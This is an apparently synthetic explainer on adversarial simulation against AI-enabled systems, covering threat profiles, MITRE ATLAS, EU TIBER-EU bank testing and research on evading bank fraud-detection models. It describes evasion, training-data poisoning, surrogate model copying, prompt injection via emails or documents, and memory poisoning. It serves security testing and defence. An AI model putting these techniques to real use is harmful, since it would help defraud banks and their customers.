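# Adversarial simulation against AI-enabled systems

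## What an adversarial simulation is

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal money from accounts at a bank that uses a fraud-detection model to score how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. The group designs its payments to score low so that the bank lets them through. At the same time, it phishes a bank employee by sending a deceptive message to try to get a password or control of the employee's computer.

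An adversarial simulation is a security test that rehearses an attack of this kind. Testers play a defined attacker and work from first preparation to final goal against a real system that has an AI component. The bank example, which comes from *AI Red Teaming explained* (b3rt0ll0, 2025), an article for the security-training company Hack The Box, shows why the test has to cover the whole system. The model is only one of the obstacles between the attackers and the money, and a test of the model alone would miss two ways they could use an employee's stolen password. If the employee can release held payments by hand, the password may help the attackers more than any amount of work on the model. If not, it may still let them see the bank's rules for holding payments, which makes the work on the model easier.

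This sort of work is more broadly called red teaming, a term people now use for very different activities. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up for a "red team" competition in which they tried to get eight language models to behave badly, such as by insisting on a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, objected that a red team in cybersecurity imitates a real attacker trying to break in, while much AI red teaming consists of typing prompts and is closer to stress-testing software.

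b3rt0ll0 sorts the activities into three. Beside adversarial simulation stands adversarial testing, in which a tester goes after one weakness of one model. A run of jailbreaks against a chatbot is the usual case, a jailbreak being an input that gets a model to drop its own restrictions. Capabilities testing is about what a model could do in the wrong hands: whether it can devise new malware, say, or talk somebody into doing harm. There the model is a possible weapon, whereas in a simulation it is part of the target.

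*Three Distinct Categories Of AI Red Teaming* (Sam, 2024), written for the AI-security company HiddenLayer, also divides the field into three kinds, with dangerous capabilities as a separate kind. But Sam's "adversary simulation" covers any imitation of attacks on deployed AI, including the jailbreaks that b3rt0ll0 classes as testing. The third kind is the attempted theft of a leading laboratory's model weights, the numbers that hold everything a model learned in training, by breaking into networks, deceiving staff or getting into the building.

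The disagreement matters mostly to buyers, because a company that orders an "adversary simulation" might get a months-long attack on its whole business or a batch of prompts, and either vendor could defend the label. The more useful definition requires a defined attacker who has a goal and must get through a whole system to reach it. A weight-theft exercise meets that standard for a full adversarial simulation, but a stand-alone batch of jailbreaks does not.

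### The attacker on paper

The attacker is first defined in a document called the threat-actor profile. A threat actor is any person or group that attacks systems, from a fraud gang to a state agency. The profile sets out what the attacker wants, what money, time and people it has, how skilled it is, what it knows about the target, and what it can already access on the first day. Sources differ slightly on what to include. b3rt0ll0 asks for the attacker's identity, goals and capabilities, while *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes cyber red teams as modelling goals, resources and habitual methods. If the system contains an AI model, the profile should list knowledge and access separately, because they determine which attacks on the model are possible.

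Security people classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its inner workings, a white-box attacker knows everything, and a grey-box attacker knows some of it, perhaps the type of model and some of the data fields it reads. If the fraud gang is a black-box attacker, it can learn about the model only by making payments and watching which ones go through. Each attempt uses up some of its resources and leaves a trace, so the test largely measures whether the bank notices the probing.

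If only that entry changes, so that a former employee has sold the gang a copy of the model, the gang can run as many trials as it likes on its own computers. It can then approach the bank once, with payments it has already tuned, and the bank has no probing to notice. The gang and its goal are the same, but the simulation now tests whether anything behind the model would stop a payment that the model has passed.

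Changing the attacker's goal can alter the attack even more. A gang that wants customer records instead of money has no reason to deal with the fraud-detection model, so phishing the employee becomes the whole attack. The attacker's resources matter too. A group that can wait a year might try to corrupt the data the bank will use to train its next model, but a gang that needs cash this month would not.

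A team that invents an attacker profile without evidence can therefore run a good test of the wrong threat. Sinha and colleagues want teams to base profiles on threat intelligence (reports of what real attackers do) and records from the organisation's own systems, and to update the profiles often. They allow speculative attackers if the speculation has some basis in reality. They complain that jailbreak research tends to skip this step. Researchers may report an ingenious way to get forbidden text out of a chatbot without checking whether the attacker could have found the same text with a web search.

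### Teams, rules and how closely to copy

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the scheme, with the Soviet Union as red, and by the 1980s the National Security Agency was using red teams to assess classified computer systems.

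In a modern test, the red team attacks and the blue team, the organisation's ordinary defenders, tries to detect and stop the attack. A small control team of insiders who know about the test manages it. In many simulations the blue team is not told, because defenders who expect an attack behave differently. TIBER-EU, the European framework for tests on banks' live systems, works this way. In such tests, only the control team can tell a simulated emergency from a real one or call a halt.

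The red team and the host organisation agree beforehand on rules of engagement, which set out what the red team may do. Sinha and colleagues list the usual contents: scope, which attacker to imitate, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, red lines, and who will disclose which findings and when. In the bank example, the rules would have to specify whose accounts may send money, which employees the testers may phish, and what happens if they come across real customer data.

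A simulated attack on an AI component can have lasting effects that network testers seldom have to deal with. Testers who break into a server can usually restore it afterwards, but adding false examples to the training data of a live fraud-detection model may change how the bank treats real customers for as long as that model runs. Sensible rules would confine that part of the attack to a copy of the system.

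The rules also set the flags, which are concrete objectives that the red team has to reach to show that it compromised the system. A flag might be a test payment of an agreed size that arrives in an outside account. The rules may also allow a leg-up, which is help that the control team gives when a stage fails or takes too long. If no employee falls for the phishing, the control team can give the testers a working login so that they can find out what a gang with a login could do. The results have to mention the leg-up, because a red team that reached the money this way has shown that the later defences were weak, but not whether a gang would have got past the earlier ones.

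Simulation leaves the testers some freedom to invent. Adversary emulation is a stricter form, in which they reproduce the recorded behaviour of one known attacker, down to its tools and the order in which it uses them. Some writers use the term more loosely. Sinha and colleagues, for example, also call it emulation when testers imitate a general type of attacker rather than a particular group. The distinction is still useful because a bank can learn from emulation whether it would have caught a gang that has already robbed other banks, but not whether it would catch an attack that nobody has recorded. Records of particular groups attacking AI models are much scarcer than records of ordinary network intrusions, so a red team that wants to include the bank's fraud-detection model will often have to simulate that part even if it emulates the rest.

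### How attackers get at the AI component

A fraud-detection model is a predictive model that takes a description *x* of a payment (amount, time, recipient, the customer's past habits) and returns a score *f(x)*. The bank holds the payment if the score reaches some threshold *t*. In evasion, the attacker looks for a payment *x′* with *f(x′)* below *t*, without changing the model. The attacker controls only some of the entries in *x*, and *x′* must still be worth making. A payment of one cent will probably pass, but it is no use to the attacker. In poisoning, the attacker changes *f* by getting misleading examples into the training data, such as fraudulent payments labelled "legitimate", and the next version of the model learns from them. In model copying, the attacker queries the target repeatedly and uses its answers as labels to train a separate model offline, called a surrogate. This method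 is described in a passage of MITRE's catalogue of AI attacks that is reproduced by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat intelligence. An input that fools the surrogate will often, though not always, fool the original, so attackers commonly use copying to prepare for evasion. Copying works best where the attacker can see scores, because an attacker who sees only "paid" or "held" learns much less from each query.

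An assistant built on a language model has a different weak point. It receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot dependably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker need not be the person using the assistant, because the text can be in an email that an employee asks the assistant to summarise or in a document that it looks up. The harm depends on what the assistant can do. One that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, while one that can send messages or call other programs can act for the attacker with the employee's permissions, or with wider ones. Attackers can also poison an assistant by planting text in its stored memory, where it continues to affect later conversations. They can copy language models through repeated queries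 too. The files that contain any kind of model can carry ordinary malware, and Sam gives the example of ransomware.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Red teams need a common vocabulary for attacks, partly so that a blue team can check afterwards which steps it saw. Most take it from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that publishes two catalogues of attacker behaviour. ATT&CK covers computer networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, and MITRE (2026) describes it as grounded in real-world observations. ATLAS covers AI-enabled systems.

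Both have the same structure. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage, such as getting in or stealing credentials. A technique is a general method of achieving that aim, and many techniques divide into sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, is a technique for the tactic Initial Access, and phishing with a malicious link is one of its sub-techniques. A procedure is the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique. Tactics, techniques and procedures are together called TTPs. In an emulation, the testers have to copy the attacker's procedures, but in a simulation they can pick techniques that suit the profile and work out the procedures themselves.

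ATT&CK is the larger catalogue. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks. Across all its parts, it also describes 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns that testers can emulate.

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), ATLAS release 2026.07, has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, with adapted wording. For example, Lateral Movement covers an intruder's progress towards model registries and training pipelines, and towards AI agents, which often have more permissions than an ordinary user account. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers gaining some form of access to the model, which may mean holding its files, querying it over the internet, or using a product built on it. The fraud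 gang has the last kind of access, since each payment it makes is in effect a query. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model, such as by training a surrogate (which MITRE calls a proxy model), poisoning, or crafting deceptive inputs. MITRE notes that some of this work is hard to counter because it happens offline, and a blue team that watches only its own network will not see it.

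The catalogue is growing so fast that any count of its contents needs a release number. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a security-training site, puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Many of the new entries concern language models and agents. Its growth also makes claims of coverage hard to interpret. b3rt0ll0 advertises Hack The Box's training as covering 80 per cent of the TTPs in ATLAS but does not name a release, and 80 per cent of the June 2025 catalogue would be a much smaller share of the current one.

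ATLAS also differs from ATT&CK in what it lets in. Where ATT&CK rests on observed attacks, ATLAS accepts techniques that have worked only in a laboratory, and since September 2025 each technique has carried a maturity label to show the difference. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three labels:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
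- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

These labels reflect whether a technique's use has been documented, not how difficult or dangerous it is. In the 2026.07 release, reading a target company's technical blogs to find out how it uses AI has the lowest label, Feasible. Anybody with a browser can do this, and real attackers very probably do, but there is no documented case. Acquiring publicly available models, data and other AI material takes more effort, yet it is labelled Realized. Scenario writers therefore have good reason to include Realized techniques, and little reason to leave out a technique just because it is labelled Feasible.

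MITRE has begun to turn the catalogue into tests that people can run. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes guidance and a first set of scripted scenarios for emulating threats to AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Testers can swap a different model into the scripts, and MITRE plans to connect them to Caldera, its tool for automating emulation. Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds are among the partners, which suggests that banks, at least, want such tests.

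### One profession or two

A test that covers phishing, network intrusion and the deception of a model needs a team that can do all three, and there are signs that few can. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review by largely the same group to compare which stages of an engagement were described in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement work (agreeing on scope and rules), scanning for reachable systems, analysing vulnerabilities, or exploiting conventional software. The cyber papers covered the stages much better, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

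The split is sharper than one would expect even between two separate fields. Some of it may come from how one gathers such papers, since a paper presumably counts as an AI paper because someone in it attacks a model. The zeros are also weaker evidence about practice than about the two literatures, because published papers are a poor guide to what commercial red teams do for clients, who rarely want the results made public.

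Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether it is AI or software, so a team that tests only one side is not imitating an attacker. Testing the parts separately also would not show whether the whole system is secure, because parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them.

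They also give practical reasons for bringing the two kinds of red team together. Cyber red teaming already has rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, shared tools and an established procedure for disclosing flaws, and it has adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices without starting over. AI red teams mostly lack these things. In one case the paper cites, researchers found a flaw that let people extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented that. In return, cyber teams would gain people who understand failures that can't be patched. Researchers have known for over a decade how to fool image classifiers with small changes to a picture, and have made little progress on a fix. Cybersecurity has a few lasting flaws too, such as Spectre, a weakness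 in the design of modern processors, but cyber teams are used to fixing most bugs with a small change to the code.

The opposing view is that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own institutions. Its supporters have proposed separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bounty programmes for finding them. They also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Gavin Klondike, a panellist quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, calls AI red teaming "more holistic" than traditional red teaming because it covers safety, ethics and system behaviour as well as security.

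Sinha and colleagues reply that the systems may differ in kind but still have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, because an adversary still takes the easiest route through the software, the model and whatever lies between them. That seems right for adversaries, but it is less convincing for harms that need no adversary, such as a chatbot that makes a lonely user's state of mind worse. They partly concede this by placing such harms outside the usual scope of cyber red teaming and advising teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists when a test includes them. An adversarial simulation has an attacker by definition, so the case for a joint team is strongest here.

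Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI red teams should learn from cybersecurity, but they think both fields have narrowed the original idea. They see red teaming as a way to question a plan, starting before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. They criticize teams that set out to collect flags. For example, a red team that attacks a bank's finished payment system can show how a gang would get past the model, but someone had to ask earlier whether the bank should rely on a model at that point in the system.

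## The European test that attacks live banks

Large banks in the European Union must undergo adversarial simulation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' computer systems that has applied since January 2025, requires selected firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. Testers attack the live systems that the bank uses to serve its customers, and they model the attack on evidence about criminals and state agencies that might target it.

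Articles 26 and 27 of DORA create the duty to test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds the binding details, such as who must take part and what each report must contain. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the first version of the practical manual, TIBER-EU, in 2018, before either law existed, and the Commission closely followed its method. The current version is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The ECB's shorter *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (November 2025) applies the framework to the "significant" banks that the ECB supervises directly. Only DORA and the regulation bind the banks, and they take precedence if the manuals differ.

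By default, banks that supervisors class as systemically important, globally or within Europe, must undergo the test, as must members of their groups. The requirement also covers payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, large electronic-money firms, the institutions that clear trades and hold securities, and the biggest trading venues and insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test, and they can add firms that don't meet these criteria. A small bank might therefore use the same fraud-detection model as a large one and never be required to take the test, although it could volunteer.

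Besides the red, blue and control teams, each test has two outside participants. A test manager from the authority follows every stage and must approve the main documents. A threat intelligence provider, always an external company, researches who might attack the bank and how. Significant banks must also hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff for some tests, but the ECB discourages this, partly because internal testers already know what their firm can detect.

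The ECB sets out this timetable:

| Stage | Time allowed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| First documents | Within 3 months of notification | Project plan, contacts, code name |
| Scope | Within 6 months of notification | Critical functions, systems and flags |
| Threat intelligence | About 4–6 weeks | Attacker profiles and at least three scenarios |
| Red-team plan | About 2–3 weeks | Attack paths, permitted methods, expected leg-ups |
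| Live attack | At least 12 weeks | Flags reached or missed, with a log of every action |
| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the attack's end | Successful and failed attack paths, weaknesses |
| Blue team's report and joint exercises | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | What the defenders saw, and what both sides learned |
| Summary and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's assessment of both reports | Findings, causes and planned repairs |

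A bank that uses all the time allowed for preparation and closure will take at least fourteen months, plus however long the authority needs to assess the reports.

### From critical functions to flags

A test begins when the authority writes to one designated contact at the bank. The bank then lists all its critical functions, meaning those whose disruption would materially damage its finances or services, or put it in breach of its licence or other legal duties. A large bank may have many, so the ECB suggests testing no more than ten and asks the bank to justify each one it leaves out. The bank's management body must approve the scope before the authority accepts it.

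For each function in the test, the bank names the computer systems that support it, any outside company that runs them, and the countries in which they operate. The control team sets at least one flag for every system and records which security property the flag concerns. Reading secret customer records would breach confidentiality, and altering a payment instruction would breach integrity. The rules forbid testers to interrupt a critical function on purpose, so for an availability flag they would have to show that they could have switched the system off. The European Commission adds a fourth property, authenticity, which testers would breach by passing off an instruction as a customer's own.

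The scope restricts the testers' targets much more than their starting points. The ECB lets them use any part of the bank's computer infrastructure to get in or to move closer to a target. They might take over a laptop in the marketing department, find an administrator's password on a shared drive, and use it to reach the payment system. A conventional penetration test of the payment system alone would not cover the laptop.

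If an outside supplier runs a system that supports a critical function, the bank needs the supplier's permission to attack that system, and the ECB recommends that banks write this permission into their contracts. Banks that share a supplier can also hold a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must target the supplier's systems.

### How evidence becomes a scenario

The intelligence provider looks for anything about the bank that an outsider could use, such as leaked staff passwords, web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees, or data for sale on criminal markets. It also studies the intent, capability and usual methods of possible attackers. The bank helps by describing each system in scope and recent attacks against it. Some national authorities also provide a report on threats to their country's whole financial sector.

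An earlier manual, the ECB's *Guidance for Target Threat Intelligence Report* (2020), has the provider start with the critical functions and flags, look for attackers with a reason to target them, work out how those attackers operate, and write the scenarios. The provider then checks whether the scope and flags still make sense. Under the current framework, the control team and test manager can also change the flags after they read the intelligence report.

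Suppose the provider has evidence of a gang that steals money by sending false payment instructions. The gang buys stolen passwords and has broken into banks through their suppliers, but nobody has seen it use a software flaw unknown to the manufacturer. Its intent suggests targeting the payment function, with a flag for integrity. Given its capability, the testers leave out rare, expensive exploits and work with passwords and common tools. Its methods suggest starting the attack at a supplier. Research on the bank then adds details such as which supplier has remote access and whether any employee's password is already for sale.

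The ECB's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) allows the resulting profile to describe a general class of attacker instead of a named gang, as long as it covers the attacker's motivation, likely targets within the bank and way of working. The provider scores the threats by severity, and the report must contain at least three complete scenarios for the highest-scoring threats. Together, the scenarios must include attacks on availability, integrity and confidentiality.

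The provider presents a list of scenarios that covers every critical function in the test. The head of the control team selects at least three of them after consulting the provider, the test manager and the red team, which judges whether the attacks are feasible. This gives the bank considerable influence over the attack it will face. The test manager's approval is the main protection against the bank choosing only easy scenarios.

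At most one of the selected scenarios may lack a basis in known threats. The ECB calls it "scenario-X" and intends it for methods that experts expect but nobody has yet recorded, or for a threat that matters to the bank for some other reason. If the bank has not chosen a scenario-X beforehand, the teams can turn an existing scenario into one during the attack, with the test manager's agreement.

Even in the threat-led scenarios, the ECB wants testers to combine the methods of several relevant attackers rather than replay old attacks, and to prepare alternatives in case the first method fails. In the terms used earlier, TIBER-EU is a simulation and usually not a strict emulation. Combining methods makes the attack harder to predict but ties it less closely to the evidence. One gang may be good at deceiving employees and another at hiding inside networks, and a test that combines their methods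 simulates an attacker more capable than either. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses but less informative about how the bank would fare against a real gang.

### The live attack

The red team turns the scenarios into a detailed plan for getting in, moving through the bank's systems, reaching its goal and getting out. The plan lists permitted and forbidden methods, including ethical limits on deceiving employees. It also sets out which leg-ups the testers may need and when they should receive them. The team may also break in physically, for example by entering a branch and planting a device on its network, if the bank consents and the testers stay within the law.

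Once the control team and the test manager approve the plan, the attack begins and lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers may run the scenarios one after another or together. They don't have to follow every detail of the plan, because a competent attacker would adapt when blocked, but any change to the plan itself needs approval. They report progress at least once a week and log everything they do so that the defenders can later compare the log with their own records.

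Attacking live systems could crash them, corrupt data or expose customers' details, so the bank must first check that it can restore the systems in scope. If the testers discover a critical weakness, the bank can repair it before the attack ends. The control team watches for alarms raised by the blue team, the bank's defenders. If a member of the blue team finds the intruders and wants to call the police, someone on the control team must be senior enough to stop the call without revealing the test.

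If the defenders detect the test, the control team can propose a way to continue it in secret. If nothing else works, the testers and some of the defenders can continue together in a limited form of "purple teaming", the usual term for attackers and defenders cooperating. In one method, catch-and-release, the defenders catch the testers and then let them resume. Weeks spent purple teaming count towards the required twelve, so two banks that each report a twelve-week attack may have had quite different tests. The test summary must mention any purple teaming during the attack, but the official certificate only has to give the length of the attack phase.

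### What criminals can do and testers can't

The ECB acknowledges that testers are at a disadvantage compared with real attackers. Criminals may spend months preparing, while testers have limited time and money and must act legally and ethically. Their contracts forbid them to threaten, blackmail or bribe employees. These limits most affect what testers can learn about the bank's internal network and the specialised systems behind its critical functions, because little about them is public. A criminal could get this information from a corrupt employee, but a tester who tried to do so would be breaking the law.

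The framework compensates for this by giving the testers information and access. Before the attack, the bank may give the intelligence provider and the red team facts that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical limits. The ECB has found that banks gain more from a test when they share more information. During the attack, the control team can add leg-ups, such as an ordinary employee's login, a connection to the internal network, or an explanation of how a system works. The team prepares leg-ups in advance so that using them does not cause alarm or delay. A leg-up should not give the testers the flag or switch off a security control.

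The European Commission defines a leg-up more strictly, as help for testers who cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The ECB also expects testers to try to advance on their own first, but warns the control team not to delay a leg-up unduly.

A leg-up leaves the earlier defences untested, and it can also be unfair to the defenders. Giving a tester a diagram of the network may replace two months of research by a real intruder, during which the defenders could have noticed something strange. Readers therefore need the list of leg-ups to interpret both teams' reports.

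### Replay and repair

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders (the blue team) that it happened. The red team reports which flags it reached, which methods worked and which failed, and what help it received. The blue team then goes through the attack step by step and adds what it detected, with the matching log entries. Comparing the two accounts can show whether the bank recorded nothing or recorded the intrusion but had nobody look at the alert, a difference the attacker can't see.

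The two teams next replay the attack and discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and how the defenders might have stopped them. They then hold a separate purple-teaming exercise, either around a table or on live systems, where they can try alternative attacks or return to a scenario the testers never finished. The testers must also remove their malicious software, close the channels they used to control it, and securely delete the passwords and other data they collected.

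The bank then writes a remediation plan. For each finding, it must identify the cause, propose a repair with a priority and an expected completion date, and say who is responsible. It must also describe the risk of doing nothing and, where relevant, the risk of the repair itself. For example, a bank could stop more fraud by lowering the score at which it holds payments, but it would also hold more legitimate ones, and its staff would have more cases to review in the same hours.

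The test has no pass or fail result. The authority certifies that the bank conducted it properly, even if the red team captured every flag, and authorities in other EU countries can then accept the test instead of demanding their own. The ECB wants banks to treat the exercise as a chance to learn, but its guide for significant banks also calls the test a supervisory tool, and the team that supervises the bank assesses the results and the remediation plan. These aims conflict somewhat, because a bank learns most from a test that exposes serious weaknesses but may be reluctant to reveal them to its supervisor. The Commission strongly encourages authorities to use test managers who do not supervise the same bank during the test. This should help, although the supervisor still sees the findings at the end.

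### What British tests have found

The United Kingdom has a similar programme called CBEST, which its financial regulators have used since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The regulators also publish combined findings that give some idea of what happens when skilled testers attack real financial firms.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests. The testers most often imitated capable state agencies, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived employees or an insider. Most of the weaknesses they exploited were mundane. Firms had left systems without security updates, given accounts more access than they needed, and failed to separate critical systems from the rest of the network. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders.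 Some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities, and some monitoring systems were too poorly tuned to detect attacks early.

Across the 13 tests, the regulators counted 469 successful "tactics", which they mapped to MITRE ATT&CK. Since that catalogue has only 15 tactics for company networks, the figure presumably includes repeated uses, about 36 per test on average. The figure is hard to interpret because the Bank of England does not say how many attempts failed, what share of the flags the testers reached, or how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. The findings are better evidence of which weaknesses recur than of how well a typical bank resists attack.

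On average, the firms rated their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence above target in every area, which should make banks cautious about judging themselves. They gave themselves the lowest marks for planning and for deciding what intelligence they needed. The Bank of England warns that weakness in these areas can leave a firm with plenty of intelligence that has little to do with its business. It also urges firms to check that their fixes work in practice and to look for the causes behind individual findings, since deleting one spreadsheet of passwords does not help much if employees keep making new ones.

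None of the published findings concerns an attack that deceived an AI model, which suggests that criminal gangs often have easier options. The findings don't show that such models are safe, because the regulators don't reveal whether any tester tried to deceive one.

### How a fraud-detection model could enter the test

TIBER-EU and the Commission's regulation do not mention AI, and neither does the main text of the ECB's November 2025 guide. Supervisors said a lot about AI in 2026, but mostly as a tool for attackers. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chief executives, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board warned that new models can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed (Buch, 2026). Buch gave the banks until 31 October to submit plans for strengthening their defences. The letter recommends exercises that involve fast, large-scale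 attacks but does not mention threat-led penetration tests.

The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisory agencies, came a little closer three weeks later. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) encourages firms to test themselves against AI-enhanced attacks and advises them to include AI and machine-learning components in their inventories of computer systems. These are examples of good practice and create no new duties. The advice on inventories may matter more for the fraud-detection model than the advice on testing, because a bank can hardly include a system in a test if it has not listed it.

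The EU's AI Act adds little here. As adopted in 2024, its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as poisoning and evasion, so this requirement covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its fraud-detection model. The Act's separate rules for powerful general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide those models and would not normally cover a bank's fraud-detection model. DORA still covers the fraud-detection model because it applies to the bank's computer systems whether or not they use AI.

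An AI model can be brought into the test through the scope document. Processing payments would almost certainly be a critical function at a large bank. If each payment has to pass the fraud-detection model before it leaves, the model supports that function, and the bank should list it as a supporting system with at least one flag. A control team could object that the model is only a safeguard attached to the payment system and needs no separate entry. The regulation does not settle this, so whether the model is included depends largely on whether the test manager or the intelligence provider asks about it.

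The flag needs careful wording because evasion doesn't fit the usual idea of integrity well. If the testers get a fraudulent payment past the model, they have not altered the model or its data. The model ran as designed but gave the wrong answer. A flag that required the testers to "compromise the model's integrity" might remain uncaptured even though the attack had fully succeeded. A better flag would be captured when the bank releases an agreed test payment, which the account holder did not authorise, without sending it to a person for review. A flag for confidentiality is simpler. The testers could try to obtain a copy of the model or discover the score above which the bank holds payments.

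If the provider has evidence of gangs that adjust their payments to avoid detection, it can include the model in an ordinary threat-led scenario about payment fraud. If it wants to test a method known only from the laboratory, it will probably have to use the single scenario-X. The control team could give the testers a leg-up, such as a list of the data fields that the model reads, which would make them grey-box attackers and save them weeks of trial payments.

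The ban on uncontrolled changes to the bank's data should rule out poisoning the model's live training data. Even an evasion test could contaminate that data by accident, since a fraudulent test payment that gets through may later enter the records as an honest one. The standard clean-up list covers malicious software and stolen passwords but does not mention training data, so the control team would have to add the removal of test payments.

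The bank would also have to look beyond the standard requirements when hiring testers. The European Commission requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must know about the bank's business, software exploits, physical break-ins and deceiving employees, among other things. Machine learning is not on the list, so a team can meet every requirement even if none of its members has ever tried to fool a model.

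## Experiments on deceiving a bank's fraud-detection model

A red team trying to get a payment past a fraud-detection model has to know how the bank processes the payment before releasing the money. The payment itself contains little information: the payer, the amount, the time, the recipient's account and an internet address. A transfer of €2,500 to a stranger may be normal for one customer and suspicious for another, so the bank's software combines each payment with the customer's history before the model scores it.

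### How a payment gets its score

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) describe the usual design in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. The software counts the customer's payments over periods such as the past hour, day and month, adds up their amounts, and compares the new amount with the customer's average. It also checks whether the customer has ever paid this recipient or connected from this address. These calculated values are called aggregated features, while values taken straight from the payment, such as its amount, are called direct features. One feature set the researchers built from a bank's records had 26 aggregated features and one direct feature.

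The model learns from past payments labelled legitimate or fraudulent, and gives each new payment a score. Banks can use several kinds of model. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts payments by a series of tests, such as whether the recipient is new and whether the amount is unusually high. XGBoost also combines trees, but builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Some banks use neural networks.

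The bank must then decide which scores are high enough to act on. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminals took $33.41 billion through card fraud worldwide in 2024, but frauds are such a small share of payments that no bank can afford to have people check every payment. Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank's staff can inspect about 1 per cent of each month's payments, so they set the threshold to flag the 1 per cent with the highest scores. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that works under a similar limit. It merges several risk scores and decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, given a maximum number of investigations or a maximum loss.

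Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. It holds the 1,000 payments with the highest fraud scores, and 700 of these turn out to be frauds. The other 300 frauds get through, and the bank delays 300 honest payments. If the bank lowers the threshold until it holds 3,000 payments, it might catch 900 frauds. That is 200 more than before, but the bank also holds 1,800 more honest payments and its staff have three times as many cases to review. Recall (the share of frauds caught) has risen from 70 to 90 per cent, while precision (the share of held payments that are fraudulent) has fallen from 70 to 30 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a model that passed every payment would be right 99 per cent of the time.

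Researchers balance missed frauds against false alarms in very different ways. The random forest that Carminati and colleagues tested had a precision of 71 per cent on ordinary data. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) used data from the same bank but tuned their models to penalise missed frauds far more heavily than false alarms. Their random forest caught about 94 per cent of frauds and flagged nearly six honest payments for each fraud it caught.

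Customers' habits change, so the bank retrains the model regularly on recent payments. Paladini and colleagues simulate retraining every week or every two weeks. An undetected fraud enters the training data as an honest payment, so an attacker can influence the next version of the model.

### What an attacker can change

Much of the research on fooling models began with images. An attacker can usually change every pixel slightly and keep submitting the image until the classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted such methods to fraud detection, where payments impose restrictions that don't apply to images.

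The first is that the attacker controls few of the features. In the attack Carminati and colleagues study, the gang can freely choose only the amount and the time. It has to send the money to an account it can empty, and the victim has probably never paid that account before. The gang can influence the aggregated features only by making payments, and making one feature less suspicious often makes another more suspicious. To take €10,000 in a day, for example, it can send one conspicuously large payment or split the money into 24 payments of about €417, which is a conspicuous number of payments.

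The gang also can't calculate the ideal features and work backwards to the payments, because there may be no series of payments that produces those features. For example, a method designed for images might produce a daily total smaller than one of that day's payments. Carminati and colleagues tested what would happen if an insider could feed aggregated features directly into the bank's system. Two of the three image methods they tried succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of the results carried over to another model.

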